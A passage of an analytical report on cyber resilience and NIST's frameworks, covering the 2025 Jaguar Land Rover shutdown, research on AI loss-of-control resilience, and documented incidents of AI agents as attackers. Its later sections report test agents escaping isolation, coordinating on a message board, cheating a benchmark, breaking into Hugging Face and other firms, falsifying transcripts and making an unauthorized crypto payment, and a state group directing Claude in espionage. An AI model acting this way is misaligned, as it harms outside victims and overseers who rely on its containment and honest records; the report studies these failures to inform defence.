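|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay informed and prepared | Knowing which customers need deliveries daily, and keeping offline backups | GV.OC-04, GV.OC-05, ID.AM-05, ID.IM-04, PR.DS-11 |
| Withstand | Keep essential work going during the attack | Taking orders by phone | PR.IR-03, PR.IR-04, RS.MI-01 |
| Recover | Restore the work during and after the attack | Rebuilding the file server | RC.RP-01 to RC.RP-06 |
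| Adapt | Change the work or the systems to suit new conditions | Replacing the remote access server | ID.IM-01 to ID.IM-03, GV.PO-02, RC.RP-04 |

The Core gives the least coverage to withstanding a successful attack. PR.IR-03 covers mechanisms that meet the organization's "resilience requirements", which could include a way to work by hand, but it belongs to a category about technology infrastructure. A security manager is likely to think of spare servers before printed stock lists. Staff could practise working on paper during an exercise (ID.IM-02), but that outcome is meant for finding improvements.

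The Core also handles adapting oddly. Three of the four subcategories under Improvement are about identifying improvements, from evaluations, exercises and daily work. An organization could therefore satisfy those three with a list of changes it never makes. Making the changes would usually count as Protect, and the organization would have to add them to its Target Profile.

### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown of 2025

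At the end of August 2025, attackers broke into the systems of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker that employs 34,000 people in the UK. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose group of hackers. JLR announced the incident on 2 September, and JLR (2025) says its first action was to shut down all its systems worldwide. Its highly automated factories could not run without them.

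So the immediate cause of the stoppage was JLR's attempt to contain the attack. That may well have been the right decision, since the company could not be sure how far the attackers had got. But it could not build cars with its systems off, so containing the attack (RS.MI-01) was very expensive.

Production stopped for about five weeks, and JLR gave priority to the systems that handled money and spare parts over making new cars. According to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), by 25 September it had increased its capacity to process invoices so it could start clearing overdue payments to suppliers, and its parts centre was returning to full operation, which let garages go on repairing customers' cars. It also restarted the systems it uses to sell cars to dealers, which brought in cash. This is the kind of prioritisation described in ID.AM-05 and RC.RP-02.

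The factories began a phased restart on 8 October and reached normal output by mid-November, more than ten weeks after they stopped. The losses lasted longer because new cars take time to reach dealers around the world. JLR (2026) reported that revenue from October to December was 39 percent lower than a year earlier.

The company recorded £196 million of costs directly related to the attack from July to September, and another £64 million in the following quarter. It lost far more by not building cars. From July to September it lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, though American tariffs also contributed to the loss. For the full year to March 2026, JLR (2026) reported a profit of £14 million on the same basis, down from £2.5 billion, and blamed tariffs, weak sales in China and the retirement of old Jaguar models as well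 as the attack. We therefore can't work out the exact cost of the attack from JLR's accounts.

The best-known estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit funded by the insurance industry to assess large incidents. In October 2025 it put the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Reuters reporter Pearson wrote that the centre counted more than 5,000 affected organizations and attributed most of the cost to lost output at JLR and its suppliers. The centre expected more than half of the total to fall on JLR, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*. That leaves up to about £900 million for everyone else, an average of roughly £180,000 per organization, though the losses were certainly not spread evenly.

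### Who paid for the shutdown

The suppliers' computers were working, but the suppliers had lost their main customer. JLR's supply chain employs about 120,000 people by the government's count and 104,000 by JLR's. Many of them work for small firms.

In late September, three Chambers of Commerce in the West Midlands surveyed 84 businesses. Morris (2025), in *Over three-quarters of West Midlands firms feel impact of JLR cyber-attack*, reported that 77 percent had suffered harm. *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack*, from the Black Country Chamber of Commerce, reported that 35 percent had cut hours or sent staff home, 14 percent were already making people redundant, and 17 percent were seeking more money from banks. Eighteen percent were outside the supply chain but still felt knock-on effects. Firms in trouble were probably more likely to answer, which would make these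 percentages too high for the region as a whole.

On 28 September the government announced that it would guarantee a commercial bank loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR. The UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee* says the money was meant to help JLR support its suppliers and would be repaid by JLR over five years. Such guarantees typically cover up to 80 percent of the lender's risk, which would make taxpayers liable for as much as £1.2 billion if JLR defaulted. Mahajan (2025), in *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*, reported that the business secretary, Peter Kyle, formally ordered the export credit agency to give the guarantee even though it fell outside the agency's normal criteria.

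According to JLR (2026), the company had not borrowed any of this money by 30 June 2026, so none of it can have reached a supplier by then. The guarantee may still have helped, because lenders and suppliers knew that JLR would not run out of cash. JLR helped suppliers more directly with its own £500 million scheme, which paid qualifying firms as soon as JLR scheduled production instead of later. This helped during the restart, but it couldn't replace the orders that suppliers had lost in September.

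The table compares these losses with the lines in the Core that come closest to covering them.

| Loss | Who bore it | Closest lines in the Core |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs of the attack | JLR | All of Respond and Recover |
| Cars that JLR didn't build | JLR | PR.IR-03, ID.AM-05 |
| Orders that suppliers didn't get | Suppliers and their staff | GV.OC-04 and GV.SC-08 in JLR's Profile, GV.OC-05 in each supplier's |
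| Lost trade at firms outside the supply chain | Those firms | None |
| The risk that JLR might not repay the loan | Taxpayers | None |

A Profile for JLR would cover the top two rows well, but the suppliers' losses are harder to fit into the framework. Under GV.OC-04, the carmaker understands and communicates what outsiders depend on it for, and under GV.SC-08, it includes relevant suppliers in its incident and recovery planning. It could do both thoroughly, but that alone might not keep any supplier in business.

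Each supplier also has its own Profile, or could write one. GV.OC-05 covers what an organization depends on, and a firm that sells most of its parts to one carmaker depends on that carmaker's orders. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, advises suppliers to work out how much of their revenue comes from each customer and to forecast their cash for different periods of non-payment. Recover would hardly help such a firm, since it has no damaged systems to restore.

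JLR also worked on preventing a repeat. Lidhoo and Thakkar (2025) reported in *Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss* that the finance chief of Tata Motors, JLR's parent company, described the systems as "hardened". Outsiders can't check this, and JLR has a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

### Resilience when AI causes the disruption

Two papers from 2026 treat resilience as a main defence against AI systems that cause harm. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents will become a normal part of life. He borrows the idea from Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Jackson expects companies to add AI agents to many systems that are already like this.

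He concludes that countries and companies should compete on the benefits they get from AI, minus the losses from its accidents. In his illustration, a rival gets advanced AI later than the leader but loses 5 percent less to incidents, and eventually overtakes it.

The result depends heavily on how large the losses are. Suppose AI brings the leader and the rival 100 a year each, and the leader loses 95 a year to incidents. The leader then gains 5 a year and the rival nearly 10, so a rival that starts five years late catches up soon after the tenth year. If the leader loses only 20 a year, the rival gains 81 a year against the leader's 80, and catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson agrees that resilience matters more as the damage grows, but a small advantage in resilience decides the race only if AI's costs come close to its benefits.

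Jackson's practical advice is useful in either case. He wants infrastructure operators to stay able to run without AI, even if less efficiently, and companies to include AI incidents in their continuity plans. He also wants data centres to be able to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without switching off the others. He recommends limits on what agents may do and how fast they may do it. These limits belong to Protect, so what he calls resilience covers more than absorbing damage.

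Most of these measures work whoever caused the incident, which is an advantage over interdiction. Officials in RAND's exercise wanted opposite responses depending on whether they suspected China or a rogue AI agent. The weakness is that companies are connected, so a company that expects to suffer from others' failures anyway may decide not to spend money on resilience. Jackson thinks companies would have to cooperate, or governments take the lead, to solve this. JLR's suppliers had the same problem, because better security of their own would not have saved their orders.

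Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, deals with more extreme cases, in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. He distinguishes recovery, a stage of handling an incident that comes after people have contained the AI and neutralized the threat, from resilience, which a society builds beforehand. The less resilience a society has, the slower and costlier its recovery will be.

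He describes two kinds of resilience. One is to the measures people take against the AI, such as cutting off networks or electricity. He suggests that officials should use such a measure only once the incident threatens to do about as much damage as the measure would. If shutting down a country's networks would cost £10 billion, officials would have to let a rogue AI agent become very dangerous before they acted. If shops, hospitals and food suppliers could manage without the networks for a week, the shutdown might cost £3 billion, and officials could order it much sooner. JLR faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale when it switched off its own systems.

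Gruetzemacher's other kind of resilience aims to keep a loss of control from becoming permanent. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from infrastructure that humans control, and power stations could have physical shutdown switches that no software can override. These measures deny the AI something it needs rather than absorb damage, so in the terms used here they are closer to chokepoint denial.

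### Does absorbing the damage invite the next attack?

One objection to relying on absorption is that it leaves the attacker free to try again. If a hospital always recovers, a gang can attack it every year. Generous outside help might make matters worse, because a company that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to spend on security.

For ransomware, the objection rests on a confusion between paying the ransom and absorbing the damage. A gang profits when a victim pays, and in Arete and Cyentia's data the firms that could restore their systems paid less often. A hospital that can work on paper and rebuild its systems is therefore a less profitable target. This argument doesn't help if the gang also threatens to publish stolen records, or if the attacker is a state that wants disruption rather than money.

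The worry about rescues is more serious. The British government's guarantee was modest, since JLR would have had to repay the loan. But ministers gave it outside the agency's normal criteria, and other large employers may now expect similar treatment. The government could attach security conditions to such help. A company can also make itself harder to attack again by the same route if it closes the way in as well as restoring its systems, a goal that NIST's engineers call adapting.

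Gruetzemacher argues that resilience can even deter a rogue AI agent. An AI planning to take control would have to guess whether people would really cut off the electricity or networks it runs on. It may guess that they would not if doing so would starve cities. A society that could survive the shutdown makes a more credible threat. This argument assumes that the AI plans far ahead and weighs its chances, and Gruetzemacher accepts that it does not apply to accidental incidents. He also writes that an AI that expects its owners to replace it soon may take large risks. Such a system would be hard to deter because it has little to lose.

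Irreversible harm is a stronger objection, and neither paper proposes absorbing more damage as the answer to it. A hospital can replace its servers, but it can't bring back a patient who died because an ambulance had to go elsewhere, or make stolen medical records secret again. Gruetzemacher proposes preventing the cases where people could never regain control, using devices such as the physical switches. Jackson sets the most extreme scenarios aside and says that his argument for resilience is not an argument against prevention.

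## What have AI agents done as attackers?

AI agents have broken into real organizations, sometimes under human direction and sometimes against the wishes of the companies that built them. The evidence is better for the second kind, because a victim, a developer and outside investigators have all published accounts of the largest such attack, whereas most of what we know about directed attacks comes from a single company. No incident has come close to the worldwide loss of control that Vermeer and Gruetzemacher plan for.

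### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its Claude model for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

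The group's software split each attack into small jobs and handed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators pretended to be security professionals testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and made the decisions at three later points:

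- whether to go from looking around to breaking in
- whether to use stolen passwords and keys to get deeper into a network
- which data to take

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack on it and exploring the system behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. The operators still decided whether each attack went ahead.

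Claude also slowed the group down by reporting stolen credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That judgement is more than a year old, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were testing stolen credentials themselves before passing them on.

Anthropic may have undercounted the human work behind its 80 to 90 percent figure, because it could see what the group did with Claude but not what its members did by other means. Its report names no victims, which makes the account hard for outsiders to check. The company also sells AI to defenders, and the report urges them to use more of it.

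Anthropic closed the group's accounts over ten days, warned the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Closing the accounts cut off the group's use of Claude, but not necessarily its access to those organizations' systems. Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed that access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

Anthropic published a further report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. Malpedia, a German catalogue of research on malicious software, indexes 37 groups under it. This suggests that many groups try to misuse Claude, but misuse covers more than break-ins, so the 37 may not all have run agents against a network.

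### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while taking a test, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a case of agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed".

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a flaw and must build a working attack. It proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the full ability of its models, including an internal research model it never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

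The separation had already failed during training in May. The agents could fetch software from a shared store, and one of them left a note there asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began to reply. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator access to the store.

OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July and restarted its tests. On 8 July the agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and posted them on the board. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

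METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part in it. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records.

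The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible as set. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents involved had already worked out the hidden text by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. The program made no such check, so days of further hacking could not have raised their scores.

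METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The Decoder, a news site on AI, says the goal was to steal the solutions. Neither is a familiar motive for crime or espionage. At least some agents had information suggesting they should stop. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

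### How the two companies found out

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

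On 4 July the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. Responders found an administrator account that no person had created, took the store offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders of the response did not understand why the message board mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and described detecting and analysing it largely with AI. It did not know whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI, concerned as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached its data.

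Two days later a different alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and on 20 July the two companies discovered that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to realize that its agents were attacking another company.

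OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 19 July, and by the early hours of 20 July its responders had removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. It had shut down all known workloads of the internal model's family by 23 July, but found one more version running on 29 July.

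Cleaning up was difficult partly because the agents left behind keys and code that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents that ran a different internal model and had played no part in the original break-in found these in the software store and used them to regain administrator access.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials for several internal services, read some private data and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

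The records the agents left are not entirely reliable. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked contained small falsifications, where an agent had made one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs that its graders and monitors see. METR also had to rely for much of its analysis on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details. Even so, the main events are well established, because Hugging Face and OpenAI began investigating separately and found the same credentials.

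### Anthropic's three test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three real organizations.

Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

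| Model | What happened | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached credentials and several hundred rows of data | It recognized that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour, and used credentials stolen from one of them | It suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation |
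| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The models faced different tasks and clues, so we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the situation.

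The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found all of them in July. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed anything. One victim was a security company whose automatic scanner had installed the package to check it for malicious code. The public registry that hosted the package removed it automatically, but too late to protect that company.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That fits most of the runs, since the model had false information about where it was, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well. In all four of those, the model eventually recognized that the company was real, and it told itself in only two that the company must be part of the exercise. These agents still count as rogue, because nobody responsible for them wanted the attacks, but an agent that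 is mistaken about its situation is a different problem from one that knows its target is real and continues the attack.

### Incidents that took months to surface

More cases emerged in the following months. Ortutay (2026) reported in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a security test in May, and that a Meta model had hacked another. Irregular ran the tests in both cases, so a fault at one supplier may explain several of the year's incidents at different developers.

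Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents turned a website into a bulletin board for one another. AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI AI agents went rogue, took over German website* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages on the site, a wiki for programmers called DSEwiki. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already made public, and that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

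By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most had happened in May or June, and that the company had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one incident, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment with it to complete a task. A spending cap like the one Denton proposes would not have prevented this payment if it applied only to the agent's own wallet.

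The table shows how long some of the incidents took to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Stolen credentials, private data and code |
| Claude's attacks on three organizations | From April | 30 July | Stolen credentials and data |
| Takeover of the German website | Spring | 4 September | About 18,000 unwanted messages |
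| Gemini's attacks on three companies | May | 18 September | Three break-ins |
| Access to an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | No access to personal information |
| Claude's false tip about a murder in Philadelphia | 18 July | 9 October | Police site marked it as spam |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | October | One unauthorized payment |

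OpenAI's agents hijacked users' accounts on Hugging Face and looked for flaws in the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

Some of the evidence is weaker. Transluce, a research lab, reported crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national archives in May and June. It did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents, though the tactics resembled theirs. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of a far higher total, but Axios also reported that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real harm. A total like this depends on what counts as an incident, since an agent that submits a web form against instructions is very different from one that steals a company's keys.

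The European Union may soon provide a more independent account. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission could open formal investigations into the attacks on Hugging Face and three other firms before the end of the month. These could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the case as the first real test of whether the EU will enforce its AI law.

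### What tests add to the incidents

Tests can measure what agents are able to do, as ExploitGym does, or how often they do something they shouldn't. OpenAI's figures imply that models have solved 700 (78 percent) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once, and some of the rest have no solution. But the test gives the agent a flaw to attack, so it doesn't show whether the agent could have found the flaw itself or moved through a company's network afterwards.

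The July incident showed both of these abilities. OpenAI's agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the software store and two more in Hugging Face's systems. They also moved from one server to several connected systems, collecting credentials along the way. This was a complete intrusion against a working company, which is better evidence than a score on a simulated network. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the agents had a lot of computing time, shared their discoveries, and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

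After the incident, OpenAI tested those safeguards with a new measure of how often a model attacks computers outside its task. It found that its standard instructions and software setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also found that an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. However, OpenAI sells the safeguards and tested them after it knew what to look for. The results also offer little reassurance about attackers who run a model on their own computers without the safeguards.

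METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of bad behaviour that arose outside tests designed to provoke it. Twenty-one of the incidents come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. These counts can't be used to rank developers, because a company that publishes more about its failures will appear more often. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

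### How fast the agents moved

The time an intruder takes to spread from its first foothold is the time defenders have to contain it. In the Hugging Face case, agents went from running commands on a single server to administrator control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's reconstruction of its own agents' activity.

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic team counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of about one every 12 seconds, day and night. A human team would need to work in shifts to keep up that rate, and the agents also attempted many things at once. OpenAI's responders had an alert two weeks before the attack, so in this case the agents' speed was less of a problem than how people interpreted the warning.

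| What the attacker did | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Found and exploited a weakness, then explored the system | 1–4 hours of AI work | Anthropic, on the 2025 campaign |
| Extracted and sorted a victim's database | 2–6 hours of AI work | Anthropic, on the 2025 campaign |
| Went from regaining internet access to running commands at Hugging Face | About 3 days | OpenAI |
| Went from one server to control across several clusters | Under 13 hours | OpenAI |
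| Published a malicious package and reached 15 systems | About 1 hour | Anthropic, on its test incidents |

Every figure in the table comes from an AI developer with a commercial interest in how people see its models. The figures describe a few attacks and are not averages.

How quickly defenders must install updates depends on how soon attackers use a flaw after its disclosure. The router botnet that Constantin described looked for new flaws within hours of their disclosure, but that doesn't show that AI was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found that a machine had a recently published flaw, fetched a public attack for it and adapted the attack to work on that machine. OpenAI doesn't say when the flaw was published, so the case shows that agents can use new disclosures but not how soon.

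Disclosure also matters less when the attacker finds flaws itself. The makers of the software store could not have issued an update for flaws that nobody had reported to them, so Hugging Face had no update to install.

### What no incident has yet shown

No agent in these accounts copied itself to outside computers and kept running there. Anthropic rules this out for its three incidents. In OpenAI's chronology, agents controlled Hugging Face's servers remotely while OpenAI still ran the model itself, so the company could end the activity by shutting down the workloads and locking away the model's weights. Nobody has yet had to remove an agent that could keep running after its developer decided to switch it off, which is the situation Vermeer's options are meant for.

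The accounts also don't describe a rogue agent that destroyed a victim's data, demanded money or injured anyone. The attack that killed 26 people in RAND's exercise was fictional. The German website and the crashed software store show that agents can disrupt a service without intending to, so the lack of serious harm so far may be partly due to which systems the agents happened to reach.

We also have no documented case of an agent working against people over a long period for its own purposes. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. OpenAI's agents came closer, because some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might help the group. But the group was trying to pass a test, and its members got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to pause.

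In the directed attack that Anthropic reported, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, according to the company. This doesn't establish that a criminal could name a victim and leave agents to complete the attack alone. The intrusion at Hugging Face makes this look feasible, because agents completed it without anyone approving a step. OpenAI regards deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat and expects them to be more sophisticated than the one at Hugging Face.

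## What does NIST's own guidance say about AI attackers?

NIST's main advice on attackers who use AI is the Cyber AI Profile, which is still a preliminary draft. The profile mostly advises defenders to keep working towards the outcomes in the CSF, but faster. It treats an AI agent either as a tool that an adversary uses or as a system that an organization runs and has to secure. It does not discuss an agent that breaks into someone else's computers when nobody wants it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face about seven months after NIST released the draft.

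### How the draft is organized

The Cyber AI Profile is a Community Profile, so it uses the Core's existing outcomes and adds priorities and advice. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through all 106 subcategories for each of three focus areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting the AI systems an organization builds or uses, including their data and suppliers.
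- **Defend** is about using AI to improve the organization's own defences.
- **Thwart** is about withstanding attacks in which the adversary uses AI.

A hospital might need all three. It would look under Secure for advice on the chatbot that books appointments, under Defend if it wanted AI to sort its security alerts, and under Thwart to prepare for convincing fake emails written by AI.

Each subcategory has a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational") in each area. For example, a process for handling vulnerability reports (ID.RA-08) has priority 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI can exploit flaws quickly and at scale. It has priority 3 in the other two areas. Megas and colleagues add that foundational does not mean low priority, and that organizations should consider every subcategory.

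They also add short remarks wherever they think AI changes something. Where they see nothing new, they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

NIST describes setting the priorities in its guidance as "a subjective exercise" based on field observations, expert judgement, or both. It does not derive the numbers from data on losses. The priorities are therefore informed opinions about where to start, and NIST invites organizations to change them.

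### Priorities against attackers who use AI

The table counts the entries in the Thwart column by function. The last column shows how many subcategories there are whose only advice is that standard practices apply.

| Function | Subcategories | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | Only standard practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
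| Protect | 22 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Detect | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Respond | 13 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| All six | 106 | 24 | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Protect has the largest share of high-priority subcategories, with nine of its 22. They include installing updates (PR.PS-02), keeping logs (PR.PS-04), blocking unauthorized software (PR.PS-05), limiting each user's access (PR.AA-05) and protecting networks from unauthorized access (PR.IR-01). Two more cover staff training, because NIST regards attacks on personnel, such as fake emails and faked voices, as one of the main ways attackers who use AI get in.

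The draft gives no specific advice about AI attackers for 39 subcategories, and for another ten it only refers readers to the Defend column. One of those ten is network monitoring (DE.CM-01), which has priority 1. A security manager would learn that monitoring is urgent but not what to do differently, except perhaps to buy AI tools for it.

This may be the right advice in many cases. A stolen password opens the same account whether a person or an AI agent uses it. In discussing how to check users' identities (PR.AA-03), Megas and colleagues write that AI will make it easier for attackers to gain access, but that the way to stop them stays the same.

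Some of the priorities are harder to defend. Using threat intelligence to analyse suspicious events (DE.AE-07) has priority 1, but receiving that intelligence (ID.RA-02) has priority 3. Managing how systems are configured (PR.PS-01) also has priority 3, although hardening systems had the strongest link to fewer insurance claims in Marsh's data. NIST may have given it a 3 because AI makes little difference to configuration, in which case the 3 doesn't measure how much configuration matters overall.

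### Containment, eradication and recovery

The three high priorities in Respond help people understand an attack but do not stop it. They are sorting incidents by importance (RS.MA-03), finding out what happened and why (RS.AN-03), and keeping reliable records of the investigation (RS.AN-06).

Under RS.AN-03, investigators should look specifically for signs that the attacker used AI, such as unusual speed or scale. The police could also use the records kept under RS.AN-06, as in botnet takedowns, but NIST gives it priority 1 because the findings help the organization improve its own defences.

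Containing an incident (RS.MI-01) has priority 2 under Thwart. Megas and colleagues advise blocking or isolating systems so that the attack cannot spread, since an attacker with AI may adapt to avoid detection. They recommend automating this under RS.MA-04, which covers escalating incidents and also has priority 2. Eradicating an incident (RS.MI-02) has priority 3 in all three focus areas, and under Thwart only standard practices apply.

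NIST addresses speed most directly in the Secure column, where it writes that incidents started by AI can move faster than people, which makes containment more important, but that "the methods of containing these incidents remain the same". It does not say whether people can still apply those methods in time.

The Defend column has one step specific to AI, quickly taking away a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges. This works only on an agent the organization controls. The wholesaler from the ransomware example could do it to its own invoicing agent, but not to an agent a gang runs on a rented server.

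No Recover subcategory has priority 1 under Thwart. The only priority 1 in Recover is under Defend, for choosing and ranking recovery tasks (RC.RP-02), because AI can help to work out which systems to restore first. For carrying out the recovery plan (RC.RP-01), the Thwart advice is to install updates, change passwords and renew antivirus and firewall protection, the same steps an organization would take after an attack by people.

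We can see the effect of these priorities by applying them to the ten controls in the wholesaler's case:

| Priority under Thwart | Controls at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| 1 | Separate network for finance, collecting logs, closing the flaw in the server |
| 2 | Second login check, decoy folder, declaring the incident, written response plan, criteria for starting recovery, checking the rebuilt server |
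| 3 | Offline backups |

Closing the flaw in time would have kept the criminals from getting in that way, so it makes sense to put it first. But once they had locked the file server, the company depended on its backups, the only one of the ten controls with priority 3.

Megas and colleagues present the priorities as a guide to what will have the greatest impact on the challenges AI brings, and they say an organization may begin with the priority 1 outcomes alone. An organization that did so would complete 24 outcomes, but none for containing an attack, removing the intruder or restoring its systems. Those missing outcomes become more important if AI lets more attacks succeed before anyone can react. One defence of this ranking is that backups are no less useful than before and AI does not change how to make them, but the priorities are meant to show which outcomes will have the greatest impact,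 not which ones AI changes.

### How the draft describes the attacker

According to Megas and colleagues, attacks that use AI differ from others in their speed and scale, how easily adversaries can launch them, and how they adapt. Two of their three examples are fake emails, voices and videos that trick staff, and malicious software that AI rewrites so that antivirus programs no longer recognize it.

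The remaining example is an AI agent that runs the phases of an attack by itself, from reconnaissance to stealing credentials and collecting data. The guidance cites Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign for this example. It therefore does include agents as attackers, but the agent in this example belongs to an adversary who chose to attack. None of the 106 entries in the Thwart column mentions agents.

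Agents appear much more often in the other two columns, as part of the organization's own equipment. The advice under Secure includes:

- giving AI systems their own traceable identities and credentials (PR.AA-01)
- restricting agents' access to networks to what they need (PR.IR-01)
- isolating, monitoring or forbidding agents that run code of their own (PR.PS-05)
- tracking AI traffic separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event (DE.CM-01)
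- deciding who is accountable for what autonomous systems do (GV.RR-02)

Only the first of these has priority 1 under Secure. Deciding who is accountable has priority 3.

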